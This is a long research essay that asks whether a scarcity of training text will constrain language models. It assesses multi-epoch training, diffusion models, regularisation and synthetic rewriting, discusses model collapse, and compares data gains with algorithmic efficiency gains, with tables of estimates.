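However, diffusion models learn slowly. Earlier studies found that they can need 16 times as much compute as ordinary models when each text appears once. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that the compute at which diffusion models overtake ordinary ones grows with the number of unique tokens to the power 2.17. For 50 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest disclosed training set, their formula gives roughly 10^32 FLOP, or 200,000 times the compute of Grok 4. This may be too high, because the Python model overtook its rival within about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP,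 whereas the formula gives 10^24, though that comparison used coding tests and models of equal size. Even if the formula always overestimates by that much, a developer with 50 trillion tokens would still need thousands of times Grok 4's compute.

It is also unclear how many epochs a large diffusion model could benefit from. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to more than 20,000 runs and extrapolated that a model with ten billion parameters could train on a trillion tokens for about 1,100 epochs before getting worse. They warn that their formula tends to overestimate the best number of epochs even within the range they tested.

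Much of diffusion's advantage also seems to come from comparing it with badly regularised models. Xu and colleagues trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 257 million parameters, on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model's loss was 3.42 and the diffusion model's was 3.48. This is close to a tie, because the diffusion figure is only an upper limit on that model's true loss.

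Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, got a similar result when they trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on three billion tokens. The diffusion model averaged 48.1 percent on six tests, and an ordinary model averaged 46.8. An ordinary model with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, averaged 51.3. Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried dropout on ordinary models without success, but they applied it to the attention layers, where Gao and colleagues also got little benefit. Randomly hiding tokens probably helps, but a developer can get most of the benefit without switching to diffusion.

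### How many years would this buy?

Suppose that compute grows by a factor g each year. Under the equal-proportion rule, the text a developer needs grows by the square root of g. If the stock of text itself grows by a factor s, a method that makes text go k times further delays the shortage by

years = ln k ÷ ln(√g / s)

Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by 3 percent a year, so s is 1.03, and that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year. The fivefold column uses the growth rate from the *International AI Safety Report*, and the twofold column shows what would happen if spending slowed.

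| Method | k | Years if compute grows 2× a year | 4× a year | 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding random tokens | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Diffusion | 3 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Four epochs | 3.73 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Ensemble of five | 3.75 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited ensemble | 5.17 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Sixteen epochs | 10.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

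The figures for four and 16 epochs are relative to using each text once. The others are relative to models that already repeat their text, and the ensembles already include strong weight decay, so adding up the rows would count some gains twice.

The 2028 forecast already assumes roughly four epochs, so moving to 16 would stretch the text by only another 2.8 times. If an ensemble then multiplied that by its full factor of 3.75, the total would be 10.6. With compute growing fivefold a year, this would delay a shortage expected in 2028 until around 2031. Even this estimate is generous, because 16 epochs are useful partly because of strong weight decay. At that growth rate, each further doubling of k adds only about 11 months.

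### Would it work on the whole web?

All of this evidence comes from small models. The four-epoch result is the best supported, and its largest test used about a thousandth as much unique text as the largest disclosed training set. The Python experiment used about a five-thousandth, and the experiments on hiding random tokens used less than a hundred-thousandth. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the advantage didn't shrink as the dataset grew eightfold. That is mildly encouraging, but the largest disclosed training set is still about 30,000 times larger.

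The new overfitting formula doesn't give a reliable answer either. Lovelace and colleagues fitted both the simple version above and a more detailed one, and both give a limit of about eight epochs for the model with 250 million parameters. For a model with one trillion parameters and 50 trillion unique tokens, the simple version gives about four epochs, while in the detailed version even a second epoch does harm. With the detailed version's constants for strong weight decay, the limit rises to about 12. Since the results differ this much at full scale despite matching in the laboratory, the formulas aren't a good basis for planning a billion-dollar training run.

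Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are another reason for caution. The four-epoch result comes from models that aren't sparse, but most large models today are. Ni and colleagues trained a sparse model on a billion tokens for 96 epochs, using one billion of its eight billion parameters for each token. It did worse than non-sparse models with either one billion or eight billion parameters. Four epochs is much less repetition than 96, though, so the result may well hold for sparse models too.

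A bigger problem is the amount of compute required. The model that got 2.09 times the value out of its text had seven parameters for every unique token, whereas the usual rule is one parameter for every 20 tokens. Keeping that ratio with 50 trillion unique tokens would take 350 trillion parameters. Training for eight epochs, as in the experiment, would then take about 8 × 10^29 FLOP, or 1,700 times Grok 4's compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach that size in about four and a half years, and the gain would equal about one year's growth in training text. A smaller model with 300 million parameters achieved more than half of the improvement in loss, but scaling it up in the same way would take about 700 times Grok 4's compute.

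By the same arithmetic, small collections need much less compute. For ten billion tokens of specialised text, such as code in one programming language, seven parameters per token means a model with 70 billion parameters. Training it for eight epochs takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Large developers already have more than enough compute for this, so these methods are likely to matter first for subjects where good text is scarce.

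## Can models rewrite or generate their own training text?

Models can rewrite web pages into useful training text, and developers already use trillions of tokens of it. In experiments, training on a mix of rewrites and original text works better than repeating the original text. The benefit depends heavily on the human text that a developer starts with. By one estimate, adding rewrites to a well-known educational dataset is like having five times as much text, but adding them to a stronger dataset is like having only about 1.1 times as much.

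### How developers make synthetic text

Developers usually start by filtering. To build FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of a web dataset called FineWeb, researchers had a large model rate 450,000 pages for educational value. They trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings and used it to score all 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb. The scoring took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026). Filtering adds no facts to the text, and the only new information comes from the large model's ratings.

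The next step is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites pages that passed the filter. Suppose a page says that the Eiffel Tower is repainted every seven years, using 60 tonnes of paint each time. A model can turn this into an encyclopaedia entry or a list of questions and answers. The new version states the same facts in different words, unless the model adds something it learned elsewhere or makes a mistake.

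A model can also expand the page into an exercise or a dialogue. For example, it might write an exercise on how much paint the tower needs over 35 years, and show how to reach the answer of 300 tonnes. That answer follows from the page, but the human writer left out the calculation. Including it may help a model learn to reason.

In distillation, the developer can ask a stronger model to write, say, a textbook chapter on iron towers without giving it a source page. The facts then come from the stronger model's training data. Cosmopedia, a public dataset of 39 million machine-written textbooks, blog posts and stories, was made in roughly this way. Distillation can give a small developer a lot of new information, but the developer of the world's best model has no stronger model to copy.

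When a model generates code or mathematics, a developer can also run the program or check the answer and discard the failures. This check adds the information that a particular answer is right, which the source page and the model may both have lacked.

### New knowledge or better presentation?

In most experiments, the model that writes the synthetic text was trained on far more text than the model that learns from it. Rewriting could therefore amount to distillation, which would not help a frontier developer.

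In *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, compared training on repeated web text with training on model-written text. It trained models with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 14 tests. A model trained twice on the same ten billion tokens of good web text scored 45.5 percent. Replacing the second pass with plain summaries of the same pages raised the score to about 47 percent, and text from Cosmopedia gave about the same result. A summary shouldn't contain many new facts, so much of Cosmopedia's benefit may come from packing information more densely. DatologyAI's own mixture of rewriting methods reached 50.4 percent.

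DatologyAI's paper *BeyondWeb* concludes that good synthetic data can break through the data wall, after a model trained on 20 billion tokens of web text without repeats scored only 46.2 percent in its experiment. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because one of its comparisons used Llama 3.1 to continue half-finished web pages, and *BeyondWeb* concedes that Llama may have added its own knowledge. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on nearly 800 times as much text as the experiment allowed. A developer that had run out of text wouldn't have such a model available.

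The size of the rewriting model provides another clue. If rewriting mainly passed on knowledge, larger rewriters should produce better training data. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had Google's Gemma 3 models turn web pages into mathematics problems. They then trained small models on a half-and-half mix of rewrites and original pages. With a rewriter of one billion parameters, the trained model averaged 15.3 on 12 tests. With 27 billion parameters, it averaged 14.8. The best dataset of ordinary web pages, DCLM, gave 13.8. (All the scores are low because the trained models were small and had read only 21 billion tokens.)

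The instructions given to the rewriter mattered more than its size. Models trained on text rewritten as mathematics problems scored 15.3, while those trained on text rewritten in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.1, which was lower than the score for DCLM. Variety in the rewrites also mattered. Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed the mathematics instructions perfectly in a sample of its output, but in a larger sample more than three quarters of its rewrites opened with the same word. SmolLM2 produced a complete solution only 68 percent of the time, but models trained on its messier, more varied text performed better.

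Some of these gains probably come from practice at taking tests. Rewriting pages as tables with a question attached raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered it on a test of everyday common sense from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training data with data that looks like the test. In their experiments, models trained only on rewrites did worse than models trained on a mixture, mainly because they were worse at ordinary language.

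### A scaling law for rewritten text

Measuring how well a model predicts ordinary text avoids some of this problem. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used that measure in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* to work out how much rewritten text to train a model on. They also counted the compute needed to generate that text, which earlier scaling laws for synthetic data had left out.

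They trained about 600 models on FineWeb-Edu mixed with rewrites of its pages, with the rewritten share ranging from zero to 100 percent. SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, had written the rewrites as mathematics problems, tables, tutorials and lists of frequently asked questions. The loss is in bits per byte of text, averaged over 16 sources ranging from Wikipedia to social media and computer code. The fitted law adds two terms to the usual ones for model size and data:

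L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(f) + F

Here f is the share of training tokens that are rewrites. F is a penalty for repeating the human text, and is zero when there is enough of it. E(f) is the error that would remain for an unlimited model with unlimited data. In the original scaling law this was a constant, but here it depends on the mixture:

E(f) = 0.701 − 0.0241 × ln(1 − 0.975f) − 0.0113 × ln(0.0001 + 0.9999f)

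The first logarithm raises the error when the mixture contains less human text, and the second lowers it when the mixture contains more rewrites. The table gives E for several mixtures and the loss of four 22-billion-parameter models, each trained with 10^22 FLOP.

| Rewritten share | E(f) | Measured loss at 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.806 | 1.061 |
| 10% | 0.730 | not measured |
| 32% | 0.723 | 0.983 |
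| 50% | 0.725 | 0.988 |
| 100% | 0.790 | 1.052 |

Roberts and colleagues had predicted from runs at least 33 times smaller that 32 percent rewrites would be best. It was, though 50 percent was nearly as good. According to the formula, the first 10 percent of rewrites brings over nine tenths of the possible improvement. This suggests that the rewrites supply something FineWeb-Edu lacks, and that a model doesn't need much of it.

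Writing the text was cheap. Reading a source page and writing a new version takes about 4 × N_r FLOP per rewritten token, where N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter, so the total compute is

C = 6ND + 4 × N_r × f × D

For the 22-billion-parameter model at 32 percent, the second term is less than 2 percent of the total. The same rewriter makes up more of the total for a small model, so the best share at the smallest budget was under 10 percent.

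The best share of synthetic text also depends on the goal. For mathematics and code it rose to 100 percent, and for question answering it approached 77 percent. For Wikipedia and two collections of ordinary web pages, it was zero at every budget in the fitted range. This helps explain why other studies disagree. Niklaus and colleagues got their best test scores with 60 to 80 percent synthetic text. In 2025, Kang and colleagues measured loss instead and found that about 30 percent was best.

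Nearly half of the improvement at 10^22 FLOP came from two of the 16 sources, a collection of code in 100 programming languages and RedPajama, a mixed dataset that includes code. FineWeb-Edu contains little code, but SmolLM2's training data included plenty, so the rewriter probably did pass on knowledge in this case. The new model predicted text better than SmolLM2's chat version on ten of the 16 sources, which Roberts and colleagues take as evidence that a model can surpass its rewriter. But chat training makes a model worse at predicting raw text, and the new model was better than the version of SmolLM2 without chat training on only three sources.

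The benefit was much smaller when they replaced FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, which is better training data. The best share of rewrites fell to about 8 percent, and the gain fell from 0.083 to 0.006 bits per byte. For FineWeb-Edu, they estimate that a model trained on human text alone at 10^22 FLOP would need five times as many tokens to match the best mixture. Another way of fitting the data gives 12 times, with a range of 6 to 45. Applying the first method to their DCLM constants gives about 1.1 times. The DCLM tests were small, at around 10^19 FLOP, so this figure is rough, but the difference between the two datasets is large.

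### Rewriting compared with repeating

A developer that has run out of text can't rely on a rewriter trained on more text than the developer has. Roberts and colleagues therefore ran a second set of experiments with only five billion tokens of human text. They trained a rewriter on those tokens alone, then used 4,000 example rewrites from a stronger model to teach it to follow instructions. This rewriter could add very little knowledge that wasn't already in the dataset. They had it rewrite the same five billion tokens repeatedly, then trained a new model the same size as the rewriter on the results.

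Rewriting still helped. A three-billion-parameter model trained only on the human text, for 24 epochs, overfitted badly and ended with a loss of 1.51. Stopping that run at the best point would have lowered the loss to 1.24. The best mixture, with 71 percent rewrites, reached about 1.16 with the same total compute. That model was trained on each human text about five times, plus 58 billion tokens of rewrites, or nearly 12 rewritten versions of the whole dataset.

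Rewriting became more useful as compute increased. At a budget of three epochs, the best mixture for the three-billion-parameter model contained only 13 percent rewrites. For mathematics and code, some rewriting was best at every budget tested. For question answering, repeating the human text was better until the budget exceeded six epochs, and for the smallest model, with 550 million parameters, repetition was better at every budget but one. Rewriting a text doesn't seem to be a very good way to teach a small model more facts from it.

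Rewriting text also takes more compute than repeating it. When the rewriter is as large as the model in training, each rewritten token takes 4N FLOP to generate and 6N to train on, which is two thirds more than training on an old token again. The comparison above includes this extra compute, but not the compute used to train the rewriter.

The advantage of rewriting text over repeating it may be somewhat overstated. Roberts and colleagues chose their training settings using a small model that saw each text once, but stronger regularisation makes repeated text considerably more useful. Their models were also very large relative to their human text, with up to 0.6 parameters per token. A model with one trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of human text has 0.02 parameters per token, so it would probably overfit more slowly, making rewrites less necessary.

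The rewriting could also be better. The researchers' published examples include arithmetic mistakes, invented details and a biology text that contradicts its source, and they didn't measure how common such errors are. The models still improved, at least on average loss, but that measure might not show an increase in the number of falsehoods the models learned.

### The claimed six- to ninefold gains

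Much larger benefits appear in the case for spending more on data. Idahl, in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, argues that open projects should devote at least 80 percent of their compute to selecting, rewriting and generating text. The argument starts from reports that better data cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of six to nine. If that factor is m, training costs only 1/m of what it did before, and the developer can spend up to

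1 − 1/m

of the old budget on data without being worse off. A sixfold gain gives 83 percent and a ninefold gain gives 89 percent.

| Project | Main change | Reported gain | Break-even share for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Filtering for educational value | 7.9 times | 87% |
| FineWeb2-HQ | Filtering in over 20 languages | 6 times | 83% |
| *BeyondWeb* | Rewriting selected pages | 7.7 times | 87% |
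| OLMo 3 | Curation and rewritten mathematics | 6 times | 83% |
| SYNTH | Generation from 50,000 Wikipedia articles | 10 to 50 times | 90–98% |

The size of these gains depends a lot on which data is used for comparison. DatologyAI reported a 7.7-fold gain over RedPajama, which has had very little filtering, and a 2.7-fold gain over Nvidia's synthetic dataset, the strongest rival it tested. The OLMo 3 figure compares finished models from two developers, and those models differ in more than their data. A company that already filters and rewrites its text can't expect another sixfold gain from doing so.

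The break-even share is also the maximum worth using on data, not necessarily the best share. With a budget of 100, using 80 on data for a sixfold gain leaves 20 for training, which is equivalent to 120 with the old data. Using 10 on data for a threefold gain leaves 90, which is equivalent to 270. If the gain grows as a power of the amount used on data, 80 percent is the best share only if doubling that amount multiplies the gain by 16. The share in Idahl's own example is much smaller. The whole FineWeb-Edu project, including experiments, used about 80,000 chip-hours, or 1.6 percent of a training run of five million chip-hours.

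Idahl's better argument is that datasets last longer than models. A model is often out of date within a year, but several generations of models, and other projects, can use the same dataset. This justifies using more computing power to produce a dataset than its benefit to one training run would warrant, especially for open projects that share their work. His proposal concerns computing power, whereas Kandpal and Raffel think training data should be the most expensive part of a model because the people who produce it should be paid.

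Filtering training text lets a developer reach the same result with less compute, but a developer who keeps scaling will run out of text sooner. FineWeb-Edu's filter removes more than nine tenths of the original 15 trillion tokens, so even if each remaining token is worth eight ordinary ones, the filtered dataset is worth less in total than the unfiltered one. Idahl therefore recommends filtering hard and then enlarging the dataset again by rewriting and generating text. This can take a lot of compute. Arcee used over a million chip-hours to produce the synthetic text for its Trinity models.

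### Does training on model output make models worse?

Training on generated text can make models useless if each model learns only from the previous one's output. Over successive generations, rare material disappears and the output becomes more uniform. Shumailov and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2024 under the name model collapse.

A model trained on another model's text can lose rare facts by chance. Suppose 100 rare facts each appear in one of 1,000 human texts. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new texts, in which each rare fact appears once on average. But the chance that a particular fact doesn't appear at all is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. The next model, trained only on the new texts, can't recover a missing fact.

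| Generation | Rare facts left if new texts replace the old | Rare facts left if the human texts are kept |
|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 63 | 100 |
| 5 | 27 | 100 |
| 10 | 16 | 100 |

After ten generations, the 16 surviving facts appear about six times each on average, so the texts look as informative as before. Real models can lose variety faster because developers usually set them to favour likely words.

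The last column shows the obvious remedy, keeping the human texts. *Collapse or Thrive* compared three ways of training successive models. When synthetic data replaced the previous dataset, the models collapsed in every setting. When it accumulated alongside the human data, they remained stable, even as the human share shrank towards zero. When the data accumulated but each model trained on a fixed-size sample of it, performance slowly got worse. The last case is a bit worrying for a developer that draws a fixed amount of text from a web increasingly full of machine-written pages, but developers can keep their old archives and give them more weight in training.

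Some remedies don't require developers to know which texts are human. In *ForTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025; published in npj Artificial Intelligence in 2026) changed the training procedure so that a model ignores any token it already predicts with more than about 90 percent confidence. Models tend to be unusually confident about their own output, so this reduces that output's influence on training. In tests on small models, the method allowed 2.3 times as much synthetic data before performance collapsed. The tests were harsh, because at each of six stages the researchers replaced all earlier text, including the human part, with a machine-written version and added only one new batch of human text.

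Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, proved that errors grow exponentially in their theoretical model without enough human data, but that a model can prevent this by keeping only the outputs it is confident about. This is almost the opposite of ignoring confident tokens. It may also make a model more overconfident, as happened when Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, selected answers by confidence in a single run.

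Sumit and colleagues' main experiment suggests that ordinary self-training does less damage than the word "collapse" implies. In each of five rounds, a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 3,000 questions and then trained on its own answers. Its accuracy on a separate test barely changed, falling from 57.3 to 56.7 percent. But it became overconfident, and accuracy on the fifth of answers it was most confident about fell from 87 to 80 percent. The researchers traced the growing confidence to training on each answer twice and to a common setting that excludes unlikely words. In one run without either practice, the model's confidence stayed level.

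Rewriting human pages is safer than any of these self-training loops because each rewrite starts from a different human text and the originals stay in the mixture. Model collapse is a good reason to keep human text and check synthetic text for variety, but it doesn't imply that synthetic data will fail.

### Does this turn a data limit into a compute limit?

Having models rewrite existing text partly makes up for a shortage in the quantity of text. Niklaus and colleagues produced FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens, in about 14,700 chip-hours. At that speed, 50 trillion tokens would take about 1.5 million chip-hours, less than the 2.1 million OpenAI used to train the fairly small gpt-oss-120b. Large developers have more than enough compute to rewrite as much text as the biggest disclosed training sets contain.

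If compute grows fivefold a year, the fivefold benefit from rewriting that Roberts and colleagues estimate for FineWeb-Edu would delay a shortage by about two years, and the benefit for DCLM would delay it by less than two months. A leading developer already has plenty of code and mathematics, so its situation is probably closer to DCLM's. Better rewriting methods could extend the delay, but generating more text from the same sources has diminishing returns. In 2025, Qin and colleagues found that the gains from synthetic mathematics text levelled off at around 300 billion tokens.

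Models can also make up for some of the lack of quality in training text by rewriting a confusing page as a clear explanation or a worked problem. In one of the tests by Niklaus and colleagues, a model trained half on good pages and half on rewritten bad pages scored 13.0, compared with 11.8 for a model trained only on good pages. Rewriting makes part of the web's discarded text useful, and it mostly requires compute.

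Rewriting helps much less with gaps in coverage. A model can turn a factory's manual into a tutorial, but it can't add what the operators know and the manual leaves out. Even for subjects that people have written about, more text of the wrong kind may not help. In experiments by Roberts and colleagues, a half-rewritten mixture nearly halved the loss on school mathematics problems but raised it from 2.79 to 3.14 on TheoremQA, a set of questions about university-level theorems. The rewrites contained many word problems based on educational web pages, which apparently didn't help with the harder material. To fill such gaps, a developer needs a stronger model, a way to check answers automatically, or people who have the skill.

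People's choices also affect how much the compute achieves. In the FinePhrase experiments, using a rewriting model with 12 or 27 billion parameters instead of a small one took five to ten times as much chip time and usually made the results worse. Changing a few sentences of the instructions, however, could improve the results.

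## Has past progress come from better data, better algorithms or more compute?

The best language models have improved mainly because developers used more compute to train them. Developers have also learned to get more from each unit of compute. Since 2019, better datasets have probably contributed more to this gain in efficiency than better model designs, at least in small experiments. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading models, was a bigger improvement than either, but it dates from 2017.

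How much a shortage of training data would slow AI progress depends on what drove past gains. If better datasets supplied most of the recent gains, progress would slow once developers had made the best datasets they could from existing text. If the gains came from a few algorithms that work better at larger scale, developers would need more compute, and possibly more text, to keep benefiting from them.

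### Measuring an efficiency gain

Researchers measure a compute efficiency gain by comparing how much compute the old and new approaches need to reach the same performance. Multiplying a developer's training compute by this gain gives its "effective compute", the amount it would have needed to get the same result with the old approach.

The result depends on how researchers measure performance. Loss on a fixed body of text mostly reflects better algorithms, because training on worked mathematics problems does little to help a model predict ordinary web pages. Test scores reflect better data too, but they can also rise because the training data merely resembles the test.

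Most estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency come from models that companies have released. In 2024, Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that efficiency improved about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined scores from many tests and got a higher figure. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked how quickly later models match an earlier result with less compute, and got a higher figure still.

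| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining only | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher's overall guess | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are wide because companies rarely disclose their training compute, and comparing just two models can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

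The statistics could also be biased. If developers with better methods tend to use less text than others, a formula fitted to their models will understate the value of text and overstate the value of software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, estimated that this might overstate the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. An estimated threefold gain in one year would then really take nine years, or about 13 percent a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who led the 2024 study, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", though he still thinks that several-fold a year is more likely than not. His best guess, a personal judgement, is tenfold.

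### Old and new data, old and new models

Forecasters often divide AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of this second category is better data. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, yet performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on miscellaneous web pages, while Qwen3's dataset contained a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and test-like questions. AI companies also pay data suppliers large sums, presumably because the data improves their models.

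Millidge says he is arguing from experience and offers no detailed measurements. Part of the difference in the Qwen3 example is also ordinary scaling, because Alibaba trained the model on 18 times as much text as Meta used for Llama 2. Millidge suggests a better test would be to train old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute.

In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author J. Han published an experiment of this kind. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes, which ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, covered the architecture, the procedure for adjusting the parameters, and settings such as how fast the model learns. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, which researchers made by filtering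 a crawl of the whole web with a program trained to predict which pages improve a model.

Patel and Han tried all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and used five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP to measure how performance rose with compute. At each budget they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text. Every model used the same tokenizer. Losses weren't comparable because each dataset is a different prediction task, so they averaged scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

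| Improvement from 2019 to 2025 | Compute efficiency gain at 10^19 FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Better model recipes | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both together | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

Better data therefore raised test scores more than three times as much as better recipes did. The two effects were mostly independent. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explained 88 percent of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations, and the rest was interaction or noise.

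The gains overlap a lot when measured in compute, though. If they were independent, the combined gain would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44, but the measured yearly rate implies only about 15. This is compatible with the 88 percent figure because a point on a test can correspond to more compute in one part of the range than in another.

The ranking of datasets also depends on the choice of test. Models trained on The Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and court opinions, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The tests were English multiple-choice questions, so much of The Pile's variety was of little use. Models trained on The Pile might well have done better than the others on a test of coding or law.

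Patel and Han are cautious about their result. Their largest runs used about a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's compute. Most of the datasets are different selections from the same finite web crawl, so the experiment doesn't cover machine-written text or material from paid experts. They also think efficiency is the wrong way to judge model research, which mainly helped by making larger runs possible. At larger scales, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and thousands of chips have to work together. A technique that solves these problems may bring no gain in a small experiment.

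### Do data gains last at larger scales?

The choice of dataset still matters in runs several thousand times larger than Patel and Han's. In Nvidia's experiments with eight-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens, models trained on FineWeb-Edu averaged 53.2 on ten tests, compared with 57.0 for DCLM and 60.1 for Nemotron-CC-HQ, a filtered and partly rewritten dataset. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which reports these results, notes that the seven-point spread is larger than the gain from the architectural change it proposes, and suggests that rewriting may explain part of Nemotron's advantage. In earlier experiments, models often couldn't use a fact even after 100 exposures to the same wording, but could when the wording varied.

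But the benefit of filtering seems to shrink as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from a raw web crawl with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent of the text. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text if they trained on it for long enough. Some models even benefited from extra pages whose words were in random order.

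Mohri and colleagues project that, for a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, training on the raw text would give better results than training on one standard filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times Grok 4's compute, or nearly five years away if training compute grows fivefold a year. Filtering should therefore remain useful for some time, but a 12-fold gain in tiny models probably overstates the gain from the same datasets in the largest ones. The projection also implies that, with enough compute, developers can eventually use text they now throw away.

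### Algorithms that work better at scale

Ho and colleagues estimated the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which innovations produced it. They first removed modern components from a small Transformer one at a time. Most gave a gain of less than twofold. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from the Transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the measured total was only 7.9-fold.

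Gundlach and colleagues then looked at whether the gains grew with compute. Before the Transformer, the standard design was the LSTM, which processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A Transformer can use any earlier token directly. They trained both kinds of model at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. Each doubling of compute reduced the removable loss by about 6 percent for Transformers and 4.5 percent for LSTMs. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew from 7.9 times at one level of performance to 29 times at a better one.

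The second gain that grew with scale came from the Chinchilla result. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most extra compute into larger models, and this advice became more wasteful as compute increased. The table shows Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for 2023, when a typical notable model used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Because the gains multiply, each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain.

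| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The total is uncertain because it extrapolates the LSTM results by a factor of more than 100,000 in compute. Changing the difference between the two scaling exponents by 25 percent gives a total anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times. The two largest items make up most of the gain in either case.

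The figure in the "everything else" row may be too low, because it is based on a constant twofold gain from sparse models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, and in both studies the gain grew with compute. Such growth would strengthen the case that the important algorithms are the ones that improve with scale.

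These results are consistent with Patel and Han's. Their experiment started in 2019, when the Transformer was already standard, and let every model use its best balance of size and text, so neither of the two large gains in the table could appear in it. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same dataset, so their experiments couldn't show a gain from better data. They say better data might explain part of the remaining difference between 3,360 and 22,000.

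Gains like these also make the yearly rate of progress hard to interpret. If a company trained the same Transformer with more compute each year, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM would keep growing, but there would be no algorithmic gain over the previous year's Transformer.

### How much is left after the Transformer?

Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that algorithms have improved much less since 2018 than popular estimates suggest. Excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he puts the gain from better learning algorithms at probably less than tenfold in total, or about 30 percent a year. He thinks Ho and colleagues' threefold figure mostly reflects the Transformer's growing advantage over older designs.

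Byrnes is also sceptical of a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. When a company adds more chips, coordinating them becomes harder, and a training run might drop from 60 to 40 percent of the chips' top speed. Getting it back to 60 percent is valuable work, but counting that as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, on top of the full increase in chips, would exaggerate progress.

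The falling cost of running a model of a given quality also seems to support the figure of threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two rates as agreeing. Byrnes thinks this is a coincidence, and that running costs have fallen mainly because developers distil ever better large models into small ones.

As a check, he considers nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold reduction might break down as follows:

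6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

This is a guess, and he says he has no experience of training language models. But it puts data ahead of algorithms, as Patel and Han's experiment later did, though by a smaller margin.

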